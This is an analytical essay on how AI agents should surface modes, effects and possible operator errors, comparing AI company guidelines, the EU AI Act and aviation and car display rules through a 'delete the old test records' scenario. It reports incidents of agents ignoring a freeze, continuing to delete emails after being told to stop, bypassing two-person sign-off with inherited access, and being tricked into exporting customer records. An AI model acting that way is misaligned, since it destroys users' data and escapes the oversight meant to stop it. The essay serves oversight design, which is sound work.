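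An agent must also admit when it fails. In an example from the new version that Clubic describes, a user wants the agent to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The agent may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

### When the user may have made a mistake

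The 2025 version listed three situations that call for special care with side effects:

- The instruction doesn't fit what the model otherwise believes the user wants.
- The user may have made a mistake in the message.
- It is unclear where the instruction came from, for example because the user pasted in text without reading it closely.

In each of them, the model should lean towards asking before it does anything costly.

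OpenAI's examples of mistakes are a forgotten "not" and contradictory details that suggest the user mistyped or misremembered something. An agent can find these by reading the message, but "Delete the old test records" contains no such mistake. The agent could still notice that deleting customer records conflicts with the wish to tidy up test data, and OpenAI wants the model to look for conflicts that nobody has pointed out. But the agent won't see this conflict if it accepts "test records" as an accurate description of the data.

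In a closer example from the new version, a user asks for chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The agent can see an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. It should find a restaurant, mention the allergy to the user and ask whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant without asking. The question is useful because it includes a relevant fact that wasn't in the request. thezvi agrees with the principle but finds the example odd, because pad thai normally contains peanuts and someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order it. That is another good reason to ask, since a strange request suggests that something may be wrong.

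In another example, a user has told the agent not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The agent should ask whether the user wants to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. It needn't ask if the user mentions the earlier instruction when requesting the cake, and it shouldn't ask about cupcakes for a child's class. The same kind of question would help an operator who had declared a freeze on a project and forgotten about it. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly. For a live database, that would mean a block that the software enforces.

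Standing permissions have limits too. According to Clubic, an agent allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking must still stop if there is doubt about the supplier's bank details. The user gave that permission assuming the money would go to the supplier.

OpenAI doesn't want the model to correct users on its own authority. The model can help someone reconsider before they send an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their decision. In the test-records case, the agent should therefore ask which database the operator meant, rather than switch to the other one without telling them.

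### Anthropic's constitution and Microsoft's draft code

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on separate rules. It doesn't cover how a product should display its permission mode, but it does address when Claude should pause for a person's input. According to the constitution, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and getting on with something else, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Claude should be especially cautious just before a destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

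After acting, Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do, and about any mistakes. If a course of action seems wrong, Claude should say so and then respect the decision of the person in charge. In the test-records case, this gives the agent a better reason to stop than OpenAI's distinction between required and additional actions, because the deletion is destructive whether or not the operator asked for it.

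Microsoft published the first draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 but hasn't yet trained any models on it. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that a revised version, due towards the end of the year, will guide the models Microsoft develops from 2027.

Microsoft's draft rules focus on keeping models under control. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that models must stay within their authorised scope, use only the access a task needs and not hide traces of their actions from human auditors. An autonomous job must have an agreed end point, and Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) adds that the model may not continue past it or start again without new authorisation. The model also may not conceal or misrepresent what it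 has done.

These requirements would help an auditor who investigates the lost customer records a week later. But the operator needed the information before the deletion, and the ban on hiding traces doesn't require the agent to volunteer anything.

Microsoft also wants its models to communicate in ways that people can understand, including in their reasoning and their messages to other agents, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). This could make it easier to discover that a main agent has passed a false belief on to its helpers. One of Microsoft's planned tests checks whether a model stops a file transfer without reversing the completed steps on its own initiative. This is sensible, because undoing work has effects of its own. But stopping partway leaves some files in the old location and some in the new one, so the agent should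 also report where each file is.

### What EU law requires

Unlike the companies' documents, Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act are binding law, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as AI safety components of certain regulated products. The articles would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that cleans up a software company's database.

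Article 13 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The instructions must explain the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people can interpret its output and oversee it.

Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee while the system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person responsible for oversight must be able to:

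- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt

Neither article specifically requires a mode display or a preview. But people can hardly monitor an agent properly if they don't know which mode it is in, so Article 14 can reasonably be read to imply a duty to show the mode. The argument is weaker for the overseer's own errors, because although Article 14 addresses over-reliance and reasonably foreseeable misuse, its list is mainly about people checking a machine's output, not their own instructions.

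Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The answers to the four questions are roughly as follows:

| | Make the mode known | Give notice before acting | Report effects | Act on signs of the operator's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
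| OpenAI's Model Spec | Only as part of the agreed scope | Yes, with approval mainly for actions beyond the request | Yes, with the main points first | Ask before costly actions |
| Anthropic's constitution | No specific rule | Pause before destructive actions if it is worth the cost | Yes, including mistakes and unfinished work | Point out the problem, then respect the decision |
| Microsoft's draft code | Not among the main control requirements | New authorisation to go beyond the scope or end point | No hiding or misrepresenting of actions | Not among the main control requirements |
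| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Arguably implied | Not specified | Output that people can interpret | Only over-reliance and foreseeable misuse |

### Where the rules pull against each other

Article 13 requires a system's instructions to be both concise and complete, which is difficult for anything complicated. Agents' reports have the same problem. OpenAI's solution in the 2025 version was for the model to summarise the main points and offer a detailed audit trail on request. The model then chooses the main points, and it may leave out an assumption because it makes the same mistake as the operator.

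An earlier OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), leans towards showing users more. Its section on "legibility", meaning how well people can follow what an agent is doing, argues that the more users know about an agent's actions and reasoning, the more easily they can notice problems. The paper suggests showing users the agent's written reasoning or a simple ledger of its actions. It also warns that the reasoning might not reflect how the model really reached its decision, and that traces could become too long to follow.

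By 2025, OpenAI was hiding the raw reasoning of some of its models and showing users at most a summary. It said the raw reasoning might contain content that breaks its rules, and it also gave competitive reasons. The ledger is the less controversial half of the 2023 proposal, and probably the more useful half for an operator who needs to know which database an agent changed.

OpenAI warns that too many confirmations can habituate users to approving everything, and Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that the risk is real. OpenAI's model doesn't have to ask about actions that the request requires. This helps catch the agent's errors, because an action nobody requested is more likely to be wrong, but it removes a question that might have caught the operator's errors. Anthropic's focus on destructive actions keeps that question but will also interrupt operators who know exactly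 what they are deleting. It would make sense to ask when an action goes beyond the request or when nobody can undo it, and to let most other actions go ahead.

A developer's wish for confidentiality can also conflict with what the user needs to know. Suppose a company builds a database assistant on an OpenAI model, and its instructions, marked strictly confidential, name the connected database. The operator asks which database it is. The 2025 version ranks a good answer first, then a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie and, last, revealing confidential information. The agent should therefore refuse, which is frustrating but lets the operator know to look elsewhere.

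A vague answer would be more dangerous, but OpenAI allows that too in some cases. In one example, a developer tells a bot called Fred to deflect questions about the model behind it, and Fred replies that he isn't sure. Anthropic's constitution lets a business keep such details private, but Claude may not actively deny being Claude, and the business may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. This last limit arguably rules out hiding a fact that users need in order to protect their data. A mode display would avoid the problem if the developer couldn't switch it off.

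### Who has to comply

The three company documents are mainly about the model and set targets for it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's document. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of that document. Microsoft likewise calls its draft a "north star" and concedes that written objectives alone can't ensure good behaviour, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. Even a model that followed every rule could report only the information available to it.

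The information an agent has depends partly on the product. OpenAI recommends that developers tell the model enough about each tool, such as whether a terminal reaches the user's own computer or a disposable test environment. This may be the most useful advice in the document for the test-records case, because an agent that has been told it is working in a live database can mention that. The recommendation isn't binding, but product makers do have binding duties under Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act if their system is high-risk.

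The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct* requires customers who build on its AI services to put strong controls on the actions their applications take, and to disclose when AI is responsible for an output, decision or action. The disclosure is meant to keep people from thinking they are dealing with a human, so "an AI assistant deleted these records" would satisfy the requirement without mentioning the database.

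Users are expected to do some of the checking themselves. OpenAI's *Release notes* warn that approving a purchase by one of its personal agents doesn't confirm the order, and that users should check the merchant's confirmation.

None of these requirements explicitly obliges anyone to keep the words "live database" on the screen, or to announce a change of mode that the operator didn't make. They cover AI systems and the companies that build or use them, but not an ordinary service that carries out an agent's commands. For example, no rule for AI agents required Railway to ask for confirmation before deleting PocketOS's database.

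## How the setting changes what is required

How much an operator needs to see, and when, depends on where the agent is working. In the test-records case, a developer at a terminal can read the words "LIVE customer database" and cancel the deletion. If the same job runs at two in the morning, nobody is there to read the warning and cancel it.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how failures vary with how much an agent does alone. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents by product name, by the tag "agentic", and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. They checked 950 candidates against the news reports behind them and excluded any that lacked a real agent, actual harm, or a breakdown between the agent and the people using or encountering it, leaving 695 incidents.

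The researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 kinds of failure. An incident can count as more than one kind. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions (453 incidents), and as high if the agent led the work while the person only delegated, approved or observed (242). Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots or voice assistants, which take few actions of their own.

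Six of the 12 kinds bear most directly on feedback:

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | A case at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | A user couldn't see which files Claude Cowork was removing until about 15 years of family photos had gone |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | The Replit agent ignored a freeze |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Lovable's agent wrote a faulty access check, and more than 170 apps went live with it |
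| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds |
| Failed attempt to stop or take over | 25 | 17 | An agent kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive partition, bypassing the recycle bin |

The same kind of failure looks different at low and high autonomy. When people had limited visibility at low autonomy, they usually missed a single action, as when an Alexa speaker sent a couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees. At high autonomy, they missed a whole course of work. An undetected failure at low autonomy was most often an error in a finished output, such as the invented references in a Deloitte report for the Australian government, while an agent working alone could carry an error into its next steps. Repair usually meant correcting something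 a system had written at low autonomy, and undoing an action at high autonomy. An action can be undone only if whatever is needed to reverse it still exists.

These counts don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. The collections probably over-represent severe cases, consumer products and stories in English, and companies seldom announce errors they catch in their own agents. The 152 failures counted as undetected include only those that someone eventually noticed. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that qualified, which suggests the search missed about 230 in all. Those 23 fitted the existing categories, so the categories are probably more reliable than the counts.

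Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how someone has set up the agent as well as on the model. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report prices, the same request would have produced a list.

This is convincing for the eggs, but the incidents can't show how much the setting matters in general, because nobody ran the same model on the same task in two settings. The researchers propose that experiment. They also warn against treating lower autonomy as a safeguard, since all 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels. That is weak evidence, because the categories are so broad that even a much safer setting would eventually produce one example of each.

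### What matters about a setting

Severity determines how much interruption is worthwhile. As a rough rule, it makes sense to ask the operator a question if:

chance the operator is wrong × chance the question exposes it × loss avoided > cost of asking

If the operator is wrong once in 1,000 times, the agent's question exposes one error in five, and answering takes 20 cents' worth of time, asking is worthwhile only when an error would lose more than $1,000. A question that exposes two errors in five lowers the threshold to $500. Asking actually costs more than 20 cents, because each prompt also takes some attention away from the next one.

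If the operator can easily reverse an action, a clear report afterwards may be enough, without a warning beforehand. But this depends on the operator knowing what is reversible. Someone using the Antigravity agent could reasonably have expected deleted files to go to the recycle bin, as they usually do when a person deletes them by hand.

Whether an operator can catch an action in progress depends on how long it takes and how often they look. An operator who glances at an agent every ten minutes has a 1.5% chance of looking during a nine-second deletion, and would still have to understand what was happening and react. The test-records deletion takes about six minutes, so the chance of a glance during it is 60%, although on average half the records would be gone by then. A live status display therefore helps somewhat with the slower deletion and hardly at all with the faster one.

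The person watching also needs to be able to stop the agent from wherever they are. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment saw an OpenClaw agent start deleting her Gmail inbox and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It continued until she reached her computer and ended the process, by which time it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She had already noticed and understood the problem, so a better display would not have helped.

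Even a complete display is useless if nobody reads it. An attacker used one trading agent's dashboard to queue transfers, and nobody saw them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

An operator's skill affects how an agent should word its messages more than which facts it should include. A database administrator understands "production", while a consumer needs to see "your real accounts". The administrator may still need the more prominent display, because skilled people pay less attention to outcomes they consider routine.

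The more agents a person runs, the more questions they get. If each agent asks three an hour, someone running ten gets one every two minutes. At that rate, the software has to ask only about the most serious actions and block some of the others outright.

Finally, an agent can affect people who never used it. One agent was testing what it could do with a gym's booking system when it removed another member from a waitlist and couldn't restore their place. Even a perfect report to the agent's user would not have reached that member. Either the agent must be unable to change other people's bookings, or someone must tell the people it affects.

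### Aviation, where the display is a legal requirement

Designers of airliners and other large aircraft have binding duties on most of these points. Section 25.1302 of the US aviation regulations, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* (eCFR), covers the equipment that pilots use from their seats. The equipment must make the crew aware of the effects of their actions where safety depends on that awareness. It must behave predictably and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that designers can reasonably expect in service, except for reckless or malicious acts and slips in manual flying.

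In its final rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained that even trained and alert crews make errors and need to be able to detect them as they occur. The rule is therefore explicitly about the operator's errors, which the AI companies' documents cover only in passing. Cessna objected that the criteria were highly subjective, and the FAA replied that disagreement comes from having no criteria.

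The FAA's *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) recommends that an automated system's displays show the crew what they entered, what the system is doing, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do next. The current mode should stay on display at all times, and the system should announce any change that the crew did not command. The position of a switch is not enough when the crew need to know how the aircraft responded. Similarly, an agent that reports only "delete command sent" leaves its operator not knowing whether anything was deleted.

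Some of the FAA's examples closely match the accidents described earlier. The FAA wants pilots to understand clearly whether they are setting a vertical speed or a flight-path angle, which is the confusion that investigators suspected at Strasbourg. It also suggests removing an aircraft's own position from an airport map when the data behind it are invalid, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s radar map kept showing the ship on its planned track.

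The FAA accepts that alerts can't catch everything, because a system often cannot know what the crew intends. If a pilot selects the wrong altitude, the crew have to notice it from indications they look at anyway. For irreversible errors that could affect safety, the design should discourage the action with a guard over the switch, an interlock or several confirmations. Many aircraft, for example, have a guard over the switch that disengages a generator's drive, because the crew can't re-engage it in flight.

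If protections are overdone and become a nuisance, crews may find ways around them, much as many users of Claude Code have switched off its permission prompts.

Section 25.1329 of the eCFR, *Flight guidance system*, requires an aircraft to indicate the autopilot's current mode, any transition or reversion, and any "armed" mode, meaning one that will take over when its conditions are met. The position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visual and an audible warning unlike any other in the cockpit. Each pilot must also have a quick-disengage control, which the owner of the Gmail inbox lacked, on the control wheel or its equivalent.

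Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes how one cockpit display shows pilots the current modes and automatic changes to them. Armed modes appear in white and active modes in green. When an armed mode becomes active automatically, its label moves to the active field and appears in reversed colours for ten seconds. If the system loses the data it needs and falls back to a default mode, the label flashes amber.

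Coding agents also have armed modes, although the term isn't usually applied to them. When Claude Code pauses auto mode to ask for permission, approving the action resumes auto mode. A display that showed only "asking for permission" would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the operator that approval will turn auto mode back on.

### Driving, where the car also watches the driver

Car makers can't count on drivers having the kind of training an airline gives its pilots. UN rules distinguish two kinds of system, depending on who is driving. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that under Regulation 157, an automated lane-keeping system drives the car in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. *ALKS*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, reports that the rules first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now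 allow 130 km/h with lane changes.

The driver may be using the car's screen for something else, so the car must suspend that activity when it signals them to take over. The request then appears where they are looking. If they don't respond, the car must be able to stop.

Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible and constantly supervises. The original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires manufacturers to ensure that drivers know which mode the system is in, and to design an interface that doesn't cause mode confusion with the car's other systems. The car must show whether assistance is active or on standby, and warn the driver when it detects a system limit ahead. If the car also has an automated driving system, the two must have unmistakably different status displays.

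Driver assistance is off each time the car starts, whatever the driver chose before, and the driver has to turn it on deliberately. Claude Code does roughly the opposite by starting terminal sessions in auto mode. The car's rule means that drivers who want assistance have to press a button once per trip, but it protects anyone who has forgotten their earlier choice.

The regulation also sets deadlines for dealing with a driver who has stopped watching. Above 10 km/h, they add up as follows:

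| Longest time since the driver looked away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Makes the request more insistent, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Starts the procedure for a safe stop |

A fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which Wang and colleagues include, suggests why the sequence of warnings ends in a safe stop. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his last trip it was engaged for 37 of the 41 minutes, and during that time his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car gave seven visual and six audible warnings. Regulation 171 would require a car to start its safe stop within about half a minute of the driver taking his hands off the wheel.

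The UNECE acknowledges that driver monitoring can't directly detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. It also can't guarantee that drivers read or understand the instructions.

The car must normally also signal to people outside it for at least three seconds before it starts to change lanes. AI agents have no standard equivalent of an indicator light, so the gym member on the waitlist had no such warning.

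Driver assistance is becoming harder to distinguish from automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of further amendments to Regulation 171 and of a new regulation on automated driving. While experts were drafting the amendments, Norway's representative worried that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. If drivers can take their hands off the wheel in both kinds of car, they lose one of the clearest reminders of which kind they are in.

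Little long-term evidence exists on which displays prevent this confusion. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 publications, 42 of them on driving. Designers had tried words, icons, colours, lights, vibrating seats and smells. Researchers tested these displays by tracking people's eyes, watching their reactions and asking them questions, usually in a simulator or laboratory. The review found only one long-term study of ordinary use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

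They concluded that existing displays were often simple and sometimes outdated, but hard to expand without overloading the user. There was no common vocabulary for the modes. A short simulator session can show whether drivers notice a new symbol, but not whether they will still notice it after months of uneventful driving.

### Agents without comparable rules

Most AI agents are not legally bound by equivalent requirements, since the EU AI Act's human oversight duties will apply only to high-risk systems. The information an operator gets depends largely on the product.

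Coding tools are in some ways the easiest case, because a developer is often present, can read a diff and may have older versions of the files. But coding agents also reach live systems, sometimes with their operator's authority. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the usual sign-off by two people. It deleted and recreated an environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. The display should show which account an agent is using, but the more important remedy here was to prevent the agent from inheriting the engineer's exemption from sign-off.

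Personal agents spend money and send messages for people who may not know what they have authorised. An agent with a stored payment card can go from finding a product to buying it in one step. Before a purchase, the user needs to see the seller, the total price and a plain statement that the agent is about to pay. Letting users cancel a purchase within an hour would also help those who approve without reading.

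An unattended pipeline is a series of automated jobs that runs without anyone present, so an agent's reports may go unread until the work is finished. At one financial services firm, somebody used a request that looked like routine administration to trick an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. The export required no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left, so the log was useful to investigators but could not have prevented the export.

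### One instruction in four settings

The instruction "delete the old test records" can rest on the same false belief in all sorts of places, but the remedy varies.

**A developer at a terminal.** In the original case, the developer knows the systems and can respond before the deletion starts, so the approval prompt should name the live database and compare its 41,000 records with the 300 in the test database. If there is no backup outside the agent's reach, the software should block the deletion even if the developer approves it.

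**A consumer on a phone.** Someone tries out a budgeting app with invented payments and later starts using it for real. They ask a personal agent to delete the old test records, forgetting that the app is now showing their household account. They would understand the warning "This includes your March rent", but not the term "production database". They may still tap "yes" on a bus without reading the warning, so the app should keep the deleted records for a month and make them easy to restore from the phone.

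A hospital administrator wants an agent to clear practice entries, or "test records", from a staff training system, but the agent is connected to real patients' records. There, "test records" could also mean blood tests and scans, so the agent finds thousands of apparent matches. Searching for the word "test" would be no safer than searching by date.

Patients are at risk, and the person most likely to act on the missing data is a doctor who knows nothing about the request. If an old result disappears, the doctor may conclude that nobody did the test. The agent should not be able to delete patients' results. If it can archive them, a second person who knows the records should approve that first, and the patient's file should show "result archived" with a way to retrieve it.

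**An overnight pipeline.** An engineer writes the instruction for a job that cleans the test database every night. Months later, a colleague connects the job to the live database. The instruction was right when the engineer wrote it and hasn't changed, but at 02:00 the agent starts deleting customer records. A message can't help at that moment, so the software has to store the name of the intended database and the usual number of deletions, and stop the job if the name doesn't match or the number is far from usual.

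A delay before permanent deletion would let people undo a mistake, provided it lasts until somebody reads the report. If the job runs at 02:00 on Saturday and the team returns at 09:00 on Monday, the delay would need to last at least 55 hours. A 48-hour undo period like Railway's would end seven hours too early.

| Setting | What to show | When | To whom | When showing it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
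| Developer at a terminal | Live database, number of records compared with the test database, a few customer names, how to undo | In the approval prompt | The developer | Block the deletion if no backup is out of the agent's reach |
| Consumer on a phone | "Your real account", a few familiar payments, how to restore them | Before the deletion and again afterwards | The user and anyone who shares the account | Always delay permanent deletion |
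| Hospital | Real patients' results, how many patients, who made the request | Before archiving, and afterwards in each patient's file | The administrator, a second approver and the doctors who use the file | Always block deletion, and delay archiving until the second person approves |
| Overnight pipeline | Intended and actual database, usual and actual number of records | As soon as the job stops, and in the next morning's report | A named person on duty | Block on a mismatch; otherwise delay permanent deletion until someone has read the report |

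### Whether lessons from pilots apply to untrained users

Much of the evidence about modes comes from professional pilots, and there are good reasons to doubt it applies to someone using an agent on a phone. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research on supervisory control was about trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Ordinary users give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. Section 25.1302 requires only that equipment be safe for qualified crews trained in its use. The FAA describes the rule as one part of an approach that also relies on licensing, training and operating procedures.

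The objection holds for designs that need training. Pilots can read white as armed and green as active because they learn the code. A consumer would probably need the words "Auto mode will resume after you tap yes".

Mode confusion in aviation is probably still relevant to AI agents, even though most of their users lack a pilot's training. AeroSafety World (2008), a flight safety magazine, counts both losing track of the active mode and misunderstanding what a mode does as mode confusion. Training should help most with understanding, so untrained users probably misunderstand modes more often than pilots do and lose track of the active mode at least as often. This holds only for systems of similar complexity. A beginner could well find an agent with two plainly labelled modes easier to use than a captain finds an airliner.

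Some evidence also comes directly from people who aren't pilots, so it doesn't depend on an analogy with aviation. Yan's participants, who came from outside the software industry, often approved actions they hadn't requested, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command.

A personal agent's user may have no training and no manual, which is a reason to rely less on what the user notices and more on limits on the agent's actions, delays before they take effect, and the ability to undo them. Regulation 171 makes a similar adjustment for drivers, who have a licence but may never have read about the system in their car. It requires the car to check that they are watching and to stop if they aren't.

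The remaining difference is that an agent has to interpret language. An autopilot has a fixed list of modes, and designers can label each one. An agent can interpret "test records" in ways that nobody listed beforehand, so no mode display can cover them all, and the agent has to state its interpretation before acting on it.
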